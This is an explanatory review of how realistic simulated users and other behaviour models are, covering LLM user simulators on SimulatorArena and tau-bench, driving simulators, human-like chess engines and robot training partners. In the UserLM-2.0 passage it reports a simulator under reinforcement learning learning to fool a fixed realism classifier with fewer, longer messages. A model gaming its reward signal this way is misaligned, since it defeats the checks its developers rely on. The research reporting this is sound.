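In a simulated conversation, a program passes messages between two language models. One is the assistant being tested. The other receives a goal, such as returning a pair of shoes, and writes the user's messages until it signals to stop or reaches a turn limit. The assistant does not see the goal, because it could otherwise finish the task without asking the user anything.

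An assistant model has learned to write complete, polite answers, and when prompted to play the user, it tends to write the user's messages the same way. When Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o play people who wanted help with maths problems, its messages averaged about 90 words, compared with 16 for real people. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* that GPT models stay in the user's role better when the chat history labels the simulated user's messages as the assistant's and vice versa.

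A profile of the user can correct part of this. Dou and colleagues had a language model read each real conversation and describe the user with more than 25 attributes, such as grammar, message length and how they give feedback. With the most successful profile for maths problems, simulated messages shrank to about 24 words.

In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) improve user profiles through repeated revision. They generate a profile from a real conversation, have a simulator use it in a new conversation, and ask a judge model to list the differences between the simulated user and the real one. They then revise the profile and repeat. Over ten rounds, the judged similarity rose from 3.4 to 6.1 out of 10, with most of the gain in the first two. The model that wrote each profile had read the conversation the simulator had to reproduce,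 so these scores measure how much of a user's behaviour a profile can preserve, which is an easier test than predicting the same person's next conversation would be.

Another approach is to correct the messages themselves. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) uses a model to check each simulated message against a list of faults and rewrite it if necessary. Human judges preferred the rewritten message in 63 per cent of 120 pairs, but both messages in each pair were simulated, so the result does not measure resemblance to real users.

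Models fine-tuned on real users' messages sound more natural, but they often lose track of the goal or stop before they have stated all of it. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* tries to avoid these problems by fine-tuning a simulator, UserLM-2.0, and then training it by reinforcement learning. The researchers rewarded it for conveying the whole goal, stopping at the right time and writing messages that a classifier mistook for a real user's. The classifier had to keep learning during training, like the similar one in *Professor Forcing*. When the researchers left it unchanged, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to fool it by writing fewer and much longer messages.

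### From single messages to whole conversations

Fine-tuning on recorded conversations is again teacher forcing, so the model gets no practice in conversations that its own messages have shaped. Such a conversation can be unrealistic even if a real customer might have written every customer message in it. Suppose a task requires four details, and the assistant asks for each missing one with probability 0.9. The assistant has nothing to ask for if the customer gives all four at the start, but if the customer opens with "I need help with a return", it collects all four in only $0.9^4$, or 66 per cent, of conversations. A simulator that uses the complete opening too often will make the assistant look better than it is. A judge who reads one message at a time will not detect this, because real customers use both openings.

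Simulated users can also produce realistic results with unrealistic messages. For example, a simulated customer might be far too polite but fail to get a refund as often as real customers do. Researchers who compare simulated users with people therefore have to specify whether they are comparing the messages, the course of the conversation or the result.

### Ranking assistants in SimulatorArena

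Dou and colleagues paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine language models. In about half of the conversations, the model tutored the person on a maths problem, and in the rest it helped them write a document such as an email or a blog post. The conversations averaged about seven turns and took more than 20 minutes. Afterwards, the participants rated the assistant from 1 to 10. Simulated users then worked on the same tasks, and GPT-4o rated those conversations by the same criteria.

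Ratings of single conversations are noisy. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point 42 per cent of the time. Dou and colleagues therefore grouped the ratings by assistant and by difficulty or document type, giving 27 groups per task. They then compared the order of the groups using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

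| Task | Simulated user without a profile | Simulated user with a profile | GPT-4o rating the real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Document writing | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The last column involves no simulated users. There, GPT-4o read people's own conversations and still did not fully agree with them, so part of the remaining disagreement comes from the rater. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with 5 to 7 dollars for a real one.

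The result for document writing is weaker than it looks. People rated all the assistants similarly except two Phi-3 models from Microsoft. If these two account for the six lowest groups, a simulator that puts them at the bottom and orders the rest at random will reach an average correlation of about 0.52. The simulated users without a profile did hardly better. Dou and colleagues later used their best simulators to compare 18 assistants, and 17 of them received average ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 for how they handled the writing task, differences too small to be a good basis for ranking.

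The profiles may also reveal how well the assistant performed, which they shouldn't. Someone whose assistant keeps making mistakes will sound critical, and a profile based on that conversation can make the simulated user critical too. If the simulated user is then paired with the same assistant, its complaints will match the real person's even if it can't tell good work from bad.

### Success rates in customer service

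Seshadri and colleagues measured success instead of ratings, using τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer asks an AI agent to change or return an order. A program checks whether the shop's final database matches the answer key and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Over 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 playing the customer to 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could easily mistake a nine-point difference for progress between two versions of an agent.

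They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of these tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The levels were the agent's possible success rates over five simulated runs, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20, so the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks is 50 per cent by construction. With American participants, the agent's success rate was 45.2 per cent.

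The gap is only five points because larger errors partly cancel out. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had failed in every simulated run, it succeeded with 31 per cent of Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent, it succeeded with only 39 per cent. Seshadri and colleagues summarise such errors by averaging the absolute difference between the real and simulated rates at each level.

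| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average calibration error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
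| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Some of this error would appear even if simulated customers were perfect. An agent that can complete a task one time in five still has about a one in three chance of failing all five runs, so some easier tasks end up at the hardest level. That can't explain the difference between dialects, because all participants received tasks from the same set of 18. The dialect gap also remained after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. Only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were 55 or over.

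Real and simulated conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failures of each kind and attributed 49 per cent of the simulated ones to the agent alone. They attributed 24 per cent of the real failures to the agent alone and 62 per cent to the human customer alone. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would therefore concentrate on the agent's mistakes and might neglect helping customers who misunderstand or omit something. But some of the human errors may result from the experiment, since participants were following written instructions and not returning their own goods.

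Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 retail and airline tasks of τ-bench with 451 people and 31 simulators playing the customer. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8 per cent of the time. It succeeded less often with four models fine-tuned to imitate people, which the researchers attribute to those simulators' trouble following the instructions, not to greater realism.

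Zhou, Sun and colleagues also combined six comparisons between simulated users and people into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour: style, how much information each message contains, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. The other two compare success rates and ratings. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people. Just 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent for people.

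More capable models will not necessarily solve this problem. Outside the GPT series, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's general ability and its realism as a user. They also tested a prompt that used the study's findings to tell GPT-5 mini how people behave. On only 50 tasks, the prompt made some features of the messages more human but lowered the model's index from 70.9 to 64.6.

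Simulated users often rate the assistant as well as talk to it. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55 per cent of the rating scale. It was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

People also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic check. They judged that 71 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures were successful, and that a third of those it marked as passes were unsuccessful or only partly successful. A simulator that matched the benchmark's success rate exactly could therefore still be wrong about how many customers leave satisfied.

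### Missing friction

People make conversations difficult in ways that have little to do with the task, such as writing too little, making mistakes, ignoring questions and giving no sign of whether an answer helped. Liu and colleagues looked for such behaviour in about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots on 16 subjects, from computer hardware to song writing. They gave seven simulated users the same tasks and compared how often various kinds of behaviour occurred in the real and simulated conversations. Some simulated users had only a generic persona, "a human user", while others had one invented to suit the task, such as an adult just diagnosed with diabetes.

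| User | Words per conversation | Distance from real users, feedback | Distance from real users, personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | | |
| UserLM-8B, fine-tuned | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic persona | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, task-specific persona | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, task-specific persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

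The distances are total variation distances, multiplied by 100, between the frequencies of different kinds of feedback or personal information. The prompted models praised the chatbot too often and disclosed too much about themselves. UserLM-8B, the predecessor of UserLM-2.0, came closest to real users overall. Its advantage is partly unfair because its training data overlap with the test conversations.

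A more detailed persona made the simulated users disclose even more. Profiles helped in SimulatorArena, but those described how a real person had behaved. The personas in this study were invented biographies, which the models presumably worked into the conversation. A developer who wants more realistic users should therefore probably describe their behavior before adding biographical details.

Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may overestimate how well chatbots perform. Their study alone doesn't establish this, because they did not measure whether the chatbots completed the tasks, but the inflated success rates on τ-bench support it. They also found that the realism of simulated users varied by subject. The users simulated by GPT-4o mini asked how to improve a job application, while real users mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit one.

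### Why the verdicts differ

SimulatorArena's favourable result concerns the ranking of assistants. It rests on rank correlations, which can be high even when every rating or success rate is too high. The unfavourable results concern success rates and behaviour, and neither study behind them tested whether simulated users ranked several agents correctly. Seshadri and colleagues tested only one agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated their evaluation with another agent, but only to check whether the ranking of the simulators stayed the same.

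The tasks may also matter. A tutor has to explain the same maths problem whether the request is curt or polite, and a small difference in the conversation can leave a rating out of 10 unchanged. On τ-bench, however, one wrong detail in the database is enough to fail the task.

Simulated users that rank one set of assistants well may still rank the next set badly, because they may overstate some assistants' performance more than others'. For example, two assistants might attempt the earlier task with four details. Assistant X completes 95 per cent of tasks once it has every detail, and asks for each missing detail with probability 0.9. Assistant Y completes only 90 per cent, but asks with probability 0.98.

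| Customer | X succeeds | Y succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all four details at the start | 95% | 90% |
| Gives none until asked | 62% | 83% |

A developer who tested with a simulator that always gives complete information would choose X, although Y is far better for customers who leave out details. The numbers are invented, but prompted simulators do tend to give details too early. Comparisons between assistants that differ in how often they ask questions need particular caution.

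### Faults planted on purpose

Researchers also need to know whether their tests of simulated users would detect a serious fault. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by deliberately planting faults in simulators. They took real sessions in which people and AI agents had built things such as apps, games and designs. A simulator replayed each session twice, once normally and once with a fault, using the same agent, opening message and files both times.

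The simulated user could have ten faults. It might favour one agent, approve broken work, stop too early, state every requirement at the start, pursue a different goal or drop the real user's firm requirements. It might also write in a different style, switch language or help the agent debug its code. The tenth fault was having the real user's dissatisfaction with the original agent as a permanent trait, which is also a risk with the SimulatorArena profiles.

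Zhou, Hsu and colleagues counted a fault as detected if at least one measure in a test suite reliably gave the damaged simulated user a lower score. Each of the three existing suites they adapted detected only five or six of the ten faults. The suite from SimulatorArena missed changed goals and dropped requirements. All three missed favouritism towards one agent, which is a serious gap because choosing between agents is often the whole purpose of the simulation. The suites' combined scores were higher for simulated users who approved broken work than for undamaged ones.

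An undamaged simulator made a similar mistake. The real user had asked for a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced the image files, while another supplied only text prompts for creating them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own suite, which detected all ten faults. They designed it after seeing what the other suites missed and tested it on the same faults, which makes the result less impressive. Their suite also did only slightly better than SimulatorArena on favouritism. Its measure of agreement with a reference ranking of the agents fell by 0.04, which counted as detection. SimulatorArena's fell by 0.03, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out chance.

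The new suite also detects a fault much better when it affects every conversation than when it affects only a few. When all the simulated conversations with the chosen agents contained the favouritism fault, the suite's ranking measure scored the undamaged set above the damaged one 99 per cent of the time. When only a tenth of them contained it, the figure was 55 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

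One fault, stopping the simulator early, improved some scores for average behaviour. The undamaged simulator wrote more messages per session than real users did, so stopping it early brought the average closer to theirs, even though the simulated users now left before checking the work. A simulator with two opposing errors can therefore look more realistic than one with either error alone.

Language-model judges can also underrate real users. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues set a pass mark for single conversations that only 5 per cent of those with damaged simulators reached. On the best measure from each of the three older suites, only 9 to 28 per cent of conversations with real users passed, compared with 68 per cent on the new suite's best measure. Real users usually scored higher than damaged simulators, so the judges did not prefer simulated users in general. But a developer who used the older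 measures to keep only the highest-scoring conversations would discard most of the real ones.

Separating undamaged simulations from damaged ones was much harder. At the same pass mark, the new suite's best measure kept only 10 per cent of the undamaged conversations, while random scoring would keep 5 per cent. These scores aren't yet reliable enough for removing faulty conversations one by one.

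More realistic simulators did not always rank agents better, either. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used their suite to test six simulators, with 351 real sessions and nine agents. SimulatorArena's method came closest to the ranking implied by real users' reactions, ordering the equivalent of 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like real users but ordered the equivalent of 26 pairs correctly. A difference of four pairs is weak evidence that SimulatorArena's method ranks agents better, but it is a good reason to test ranking and realism separately.

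### Good averages and usable conversations

Simulated users can be realistic on average but not individually, as in the gambling task, so *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* counts usable conversations. In a usable conversation, the simulated user conveys at least 80 per cent of the goal, ends the conversation explicitly and avoids basic faults such as repeating itself. At least one of three detectors must also classify its messages as human-written. UserLM-2.0 produced usable conversations 46.2 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent for the best earlier simulator. UserLM-8B, one of the earlier simulators, had good averages in the study by Liu and colleagues, but at most about one in seven of its conversations was usable. Prompted models conveyed their goals well but sounded less natural. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, passed the test of naturalness in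 only 10.2 per cent of conversations.

The comparison favours UserLM-2.0, because its training rewarded nearly the same qualities that define a usable conversation. The standard is also low, since a conversation needs to pass only one of three detectors. Even so, more than half of UserLM-2.0's conversations failed.

The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone reading simulated conversations to learn why an assistant fails needs each one to make sense, while someone estimating a success rate needs the right mixture of users. Keeping only usable conversations can distort that mixture. Real users sometimes give up on a bad assistant before explaining everything they want. Under this definition, a simulated user who does the same counts as a failure, and UserLM-2.0's training penalised it for stopping early. A developer therefore couldn't use the conversations that pass to estimate how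 many people will abandon an assistant.

### Long conversations and weeks of use

All these comparisons cover short periods. Dou and colleagues leave use over several sessions to future work. Liu and colleagues ended their simulated conversations after at most ten turns, and UserLM-2.0 was trained on conversations with at most five user messages. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues allowed up to 30 user messages, but people wrote more than 65 in a tenth of the study's longer real sessions.

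Long conversations create a risk of persona drift, in which a simulated user gradually departs from its profile. The planted-fault study contains possible examples from simulators without planted faults. One simulated user, whose profile required an image in 8K resolution, dropped that requirement during the conversation and approved a much smaller image. Another played a real user who had only reported what was going wrong, but it was naming the faulty line of code by its 15th message and dictating code by its 25th. These cases show that simulated users can depart from their profiles, but not that they do so more often as a conversation gets longer.

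Averages over a whole conversation can hide drift. If real users are polite in 15 per cent of their messages throughout, a simulator that starts at 5 per cent and rises steadily to 25 per cent will match their average. To find the drift, a researcher would have to score each message against the profile and plot the scores by position in the conversation. The researcher would have to do the same for real users, because they also change as they become tired or impatient.

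None of these studies checks a simulated user against the real person's behaviour over several weeks, so they provide no evidence about whether simulated users learn an assistant's weaknesses, come to trust it or lose interest at the same rate as people. A profile based on one conversation describes none of these changes. Mehri and colleagues' method comes closest to what a long-run simulation would need, because it separates a person's habits from the current task and can combine them with a new task, but it treats the habits as fixed.

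A proper test would need records of the same people over time, such as those from the four-week chatbot trial that Fang and colleagues published in 2025. Researchers could build each profile from someone's first week, simulate the next three, and compare the simulated changes in conversation length, content and tone with the real ones. They should also compare the simulation with a forecast that every later week will resemble the first, because a simulator that does no better than this hasn't learned how people's conversations change.

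The simulation would also have to include the days when people don't open the chatbot. In the studies described here, a program starts every conversation and supplies the goal, so the simulations don't model whether a user comes back the next day.

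## Models of drivers, game players and AI agents

Researchers need a human reader or another language model to judge whether a whole simulated conversation is realistic, and both make mistakes. In driving, researchers can count collisions instead, and in chess they can count wins.

### Replay and free-running scores in driving

A self-driving car uses a program called a planner to choose its path, and many planners learn by imitating human drivers. *NuPlan* (2021), a benchmark for planners, defines three tests on recorded traffic.

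| Test | What moves the planner's car | What moves the other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | The recording | The recording |
| Non-reactive closed-loop | The planner | The recording |
| Reactive closed-loop | The planner | A model that reacts to the planner's car |

The open-loop test gives a replay score based on how closely the planner's proposals match the human driver's path. In both closed-loop tests, the planner runs freely.

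Suppose two planners each misplace the car by 2 centimetres every tenth of a second. One alternates between left and right, while the other always errs left. Replay gives them the same score because it puts the car back on the human's path after every step. If they drive for eight seconds without correcting their position, the first car is still within 2 centimetres of the path, but the second is 1.6 metres away and probably out of its lane.

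*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) reported that a trained driving model's prediction error on recorded data was not necessarily correlated with how well it drove, and that two models with identical error could drive very differently. Choosing better validation data and a better error measure improved the correlation significantly, so replay scores still have some value.

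*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found a partial trade-off between open-loop and closed-loop performance. It combines a rule-based planner with a network that forecasts the human driver's path. Adding the forecasts raised the open-loop score, but the car carried out exactly the same manoeuvres. At least part of an open-loop score can therefore reflect predictions that have no effect on the driving.

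The nuPlan results in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) follow the same pattern. Learned planners did very well in the open-loop test, but the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following the car in front, scored highest in the closed-loop tests. Learned planners got into situations missing from their training data, and neither more varied data nor closed-loop training solved the problem.

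This result does not show that the formula is a better model of people. Closed-loop scores for planners measure how well the car drives, and a planner that follows a cautious rule can score well without driving like a person. The simulated traffic also followed a similar formula, which the paper acknowledges may have given the rule-based planner an unfair advantage.

Replayed traffic can distort closed-loop scores too. Recorded cars can't brake for a planner that drives differently from the original human driver, so they may run into it. If the planner drives faster than the human did, objects can suddenly appear in front of the car. A collision in such a test may therefore be caused by the replay rather than by a planner error.

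### The Waymo challenge

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), from the self-driving company Waymo, tests models of the other road users in free-running simulation. It defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. A simulator receives about one second of recorded traffic and continues it for eight seconds, in 80 steps. It does this 32 times for each scene, which can contain up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

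According to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), the evaluator scores a simulator by building histograms from its 32 simulated futures and using them to compute how probable the recorded future is. As a simplified example, suppose a simulated car goes straight on in 24 runs and turns in 8. If the real car turned, the simulator gave this a probability of 0.25. If a quarter of real drivers turn at such junctions, this simulator will have a lower average log loss than one that turns half the time or almost never. So the challenge rewards a simulator for having the right amount of variety, which a count of exact matches would not do.

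The evaluator doesn't compare whole paths directly, because their probabilities are too hard to compute. According to *UniMM* (2025), it uses three groups of measurements:

- speed and acceleration, both along the path and in turning;
- distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision;
- distance to the edge of the road and driving off it.

The overall realism score is a weighted combination of these. A simulator could therefore match the usual speeds and the usual distances from the road edge even if its slow cars are not the ones that pull over.

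*Multiverse Transformer* (2023) came first in the 2023 challenge with a realism score of 0.5168. Even an exact model of drivers would score below the maximum, and the score is not the proportion of simulated movements that were correct.

A less useful simulator can also score higher. *SceneDiffuser* (2024) reports that generating all eight seconds at once gave higher realism than generating them in stages. But the simulated road users then couldn't react to the tested car, so the challenge's rules exclude this method. A developer who wants to know whether other drivers will brake for a car running a new planner would have to generate in stages and accept the lower score.

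Rare failures have little effect on the score. If a simulated driver leaves the road without reason in 1 per cent of runs, there is a 72 per cent chance that this will not happen in any of the 32 runs for a scene. Such failures would appear among the nearly 45,000 test scenes but would barely change the average. Including stationary vehicles can also hide problems, because a parked car is easy to simulate. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation* therefore excludes them from an additional test of its own.

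An eighty-step run is long compared with one-step prediction, but it covers only eight seconds of driving. A good score supports using a simulator for brief encounters, such as merges and junctions, which are much of what a planner has to handle. It is not evidence that the simulator can model a driver who becomes impatient after ten minutes in a traffic jam.

### Chess bots that imitate people

Chess has longer runs and a standard measure of their results. A player's Elo rating rises with wins and falls with losses. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

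$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 points gives 91 per cent.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human chess moves. Each network learned from 12 million games on the website Lichess between players in one rating band, from 1100 to 1900. At their best, the networks predicted 51 to 53 per cent of moves, compared with 46 per cent for the chess engine Leela and 41 per cent for the engine Stockfish. Each network was most accurate for players rated near its training band.

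Websites often weaken the chess engine Stockfish for human opponents by limiting how many moves ahead it can search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the strongest versions of Stockfish generally predicted even weak players' moves best, although those versions play far better than weak players do. A weakened engine can therefore win half its games against someone without making the same mistakes as that person.

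Maia showed the reverse gap when it played whole games. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues write in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each Maia plays above the level of the players it learned from. In an old snapshot, Lichess listed maia1, the bot trained on 1100-rated players, at 1510 in rapid games. If that rating was accurate, maia1 would score about 91 per cent against those players.

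But the claim doesn't seem to hold for every bot. maia9, which was trained on 1900-rated players, had a Lichess rating of 1751. Both figures are single snapshots, and people choose to play these bots, so the opponents are not a random sample. According to the *maia chess* code repository, the networks play the same move every time in a given position. The Lichess bots use opening books for variety, but a regular opponent could still learn their weaknesses.

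### Always playing the likeliest move

Anderson and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players. Individual players' mistakes tend to average out because Maia always plays the move it predicts is most likely.

| Position | What real players do | How often they go wrong | How often the bot goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes | 40% find the good move, and 10% make each of six different mistakes | 60% | Never |
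| One tempting mistake | 45% make the same mistake, and the rest split between two good moves | 45% | Always |

A bot that always plays the likeliest move can be stronger or weaker than the people it imitates, even if its probabilities are exactly right. If a game contains five positions with scattered mistakes and one with a tempting mistake, a real player makes 3.45 mistakes on average and the bot makes one. If it contains one position with scattered mistakes and five with a tempting mistake, the real player averages 2.85 mistakes and the bot makes five.

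One-move accuracy can't show this, because it only measures how often the model's most likely move matches the one the person played. It is the same whether the program later plays that move or picks a move at random according to the model's probabilities.

Drawing moves at random from the model's predicted distribution removes the committee effect, but it exposes errors in the small probabilities. Suppose a grandmaster makes a losing blunder on 0.2 per cent of moves, and the model gives such blunders a probability of 2 per cent. The error adds only about 0.02 nats to the log loss on an ordinary move and usually does not change which move is most likely. Over 40 moves, however, the model has a 55 per cent chance of making at least one losing blunder, compared with 8 per cent for the grandmaster.

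### Testing whole games against people

In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested both ways of choosing moves. They trained a model called Allie on 91 million Lichess games to predict moves, thinking times and resignations. Several versions of Allie and the Maia networks then played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. This is an unusually good test of a behaviour model because real people reacted to the model's own moves.

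Zhang and colleagues grouped the opponents by rating and compared each group's average rating with the strength the bot showed against that group. Two versions of Allie also used search, trying out possible continuations before moving. One searched the same amount in every position, while the adaptive version searched longer where it predicted a person would think longer. For Maia, the researchers used the network closest to the player's rating.

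| System | One-move accuracy | Average error in strength, Elo | Strength against 1100-rated players | Strength against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, random draws | 55.7% | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, likeliest move, set to 2500 | | 328 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, equal search | 55.9% | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 55.9% | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

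One-move accuracy predicts the other columns poorly. Allie with random draws was four percentage points more accurate than Maia at predicting moves, but its average error in strength was only 19 points smaller. Adding adaptive search raised accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points but cut the error from 127 points to 49. The two versions with search were equally accurate on single moves, yet the adaptive version matched people's strength much better.

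The version that always played the likeliest move imitated 2500-rated players whatever the opponent's rating, so its large average error is not a fair test of that method. The last column is a better comparison, because the version with random draws also aimed for about 2500 there. In that column, playing the likeliest move raised strength by roughly 120 points. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which a model trained on human games played better than the people in its data when the program favoured likelier moves.

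Both versions still fell well short of 2500. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a network that only imitates their moves does not reliably reproduce the results of that calculation. Adding search supplies some of the missing calculation. But McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia's predictions worse, so whether it helps depends on the model and the players it imitates.

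Adaptive search improved Allie's one-move accuracy for players rated 2300 or higher, but the improvement mostly didn't show in the average over all players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) found a similar pattern after combining Maia-3, a newer model, with Stockfish's analysis. Log loss fell by only 0.5 per cent for players rated between 2500 and 2600, but by 22 per cent for those above 3000. Researchers can therefore find some faults in a long simulation by breaking down the model's one-step scores by type of player.

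Carlson's result for the strongest players is based on only 105 people. He removed engine accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules, which together had supplied between 76 and 98 per cent of the data above a rating of 3000. A model trained on the unfiltered data would have learned largely from machines at that level, and it would still have scored well on an equally unfiltered test set.

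Matching people's strength doesn't make every part of a game realistic. Zhang and colleagues counted Allie as resigning when it rated resignation more likely than any move and evaluated its position as nearly lost. This happened in 86 per cent of the positions where people resigned and in 0.1 per cent of the others. If the false resignations were spread evenly, about 4 per cent of 40-decision games would contain one. Opponents also complained that Allie blundered late in games, although its one-move accuracy was higher then. They knew they were playing a bot, which may have influenced what they noticed.

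Maia-3 has the highest one-move accuracy of these models. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1 per cent for Maia-3, compared with 55.9 per cent for Allie with adaptive search and 52.0 per cent for Maia-2. Given Allie's results, a lead of 1.2 percentage points over Allie is weak evidence that Maia-3 also plays whole games at a more human level.

### A simulated novice with an expert's knowledge

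Maia-2 is a single network that imitates chess players of every level. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside the network when it plays as a novice. The researchers chose positions in which it blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's internal activity.

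The classifiers were about 96 per cent accurate at every rating, so the simulated novice still represented threats that it failed to act on. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the output layer, the network found the best move in 83 per cent of new positions at the lowest ratings, up from 14 per cent. The new layer was trained on examples of best moves, so this doesn't prove that the original network could have used the information without retraining.

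Real novices sometimes see a threat and ignore it too, but some have never learned to recognise it. A simulated student can therefore make the same mistakes as a real one for a different reason, which matters if a researcher wants to know how long the real student would need to learn the concept. Jiao and colleagues tested single positions, so it remains unclear how the simulated student's hidden knowledge affects a whole game.

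### Simulated people as training partners for robots

Developers also use behaviour models as partners from which a robot can learn by trial and error. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, tested whether the model that most resembles people is the best partner. They ran the test in motorway driving and in a task where a person hands an object to a robot.

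They built eight models of drivers and six of people handing over objects, trained a robot policy with each, and tested every policy against a full set of models fitted to different recordings. They also scored how closely each model's movements resembled real ones, using several measures. To judge a measure, they looked at the policy trained with the model it ranked highest:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best policy's reward} - \text{chosen policy's reward}}{\text{best policy's reward} - \text{worst policy's reward}}$$

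A regret of 0 means that the measure picked the best training partner, and 1 means that it picked the worst.

| Measure of likeness | Regret in driving | Regret in handover |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in features such as speed | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance, which compares averages and spreads | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density, which rewards movements close to many real ones | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

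The ranges for Fréchet distance and density come from changing the size of the network that summarised the movements. No measure worked consistently across both tasks and all settings. In the handover task, the worst robot was trained with the model whose average features were closest to people's.

The driving result supports likeness less than it seems to, because the winning model had a crash rate of 63 per cent, even though it matched people's speeds, accelerations and distances closely and trained the best policy. Cars that accelerated at random scored better on the likeness measure than a rule-based model that hardly ever crashed. The measure compares the overall distribution of each feature, so it can miss the rare combination of speed and distance that causes a crash.

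The policies never interacted with real people, which limits what we can conclude from the study about robots in use. Most of the driver models also crashed often, so a policy trained with erratic drivers may have done well partly because the test contained so many of them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Intelligent Driver Model almost never crashed, and the policy trained with it still scored lower against it than five of the other policies did. Those five included all three policies trained with crash-prone learned models.

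Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners can make a policy more robust as long as their behaviour still has some structure. Policies trained with the random drivers did poorly. A developer choosing a training partner should therefore compare the policies that each candidate produces, ideally by testing them with real people. That comparison won't show whether the partner is realistic enough to forecast what people will do.

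### When the subject is an AI agent

With a person, researchers see only one continuation of each history. If a user gives up after 40 messages, researchers can't return that user to message 20 to see how often they would give up again. Researchers can restart an AI agent from a saved state as many times as compute allows, so they can compare whole simulated runs with whole real ones at any horizon.

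Suppose an agent is repairing a program, and a researcher saves the full state after step 40. The researcher then runs the agent from that state to the end 500 times, and it abandons the task in 30 per cent of the runs. A behaviour model of the agent, started from the same state, abandons it in 12 per cent. The standard error of the agent's rate is about 2 percentage points, so the model is clearly wrong about this outcome, even if its log loss is good. The researcher can also compare two batches of real runs to see how much difference to expect from chance alone.

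The imitation-learning experiments by Foster and colleagues had this advantage because their experts were AI policies. But an agent that uses a browser and edits files has a much larger range of situations and actions than a walking robot or an Atari player, so its imitators may not perform as well over long runs.

Saving the state is also harder for such an agent than for a game. The researcher has to restore the conversation, the files, the agent's stored notes and every outside service it uses. If a website has changed since the original run, that alone may make the agent act differently. Reruns are also limited when the agent works with people, because people can't be returned to an earlier state.

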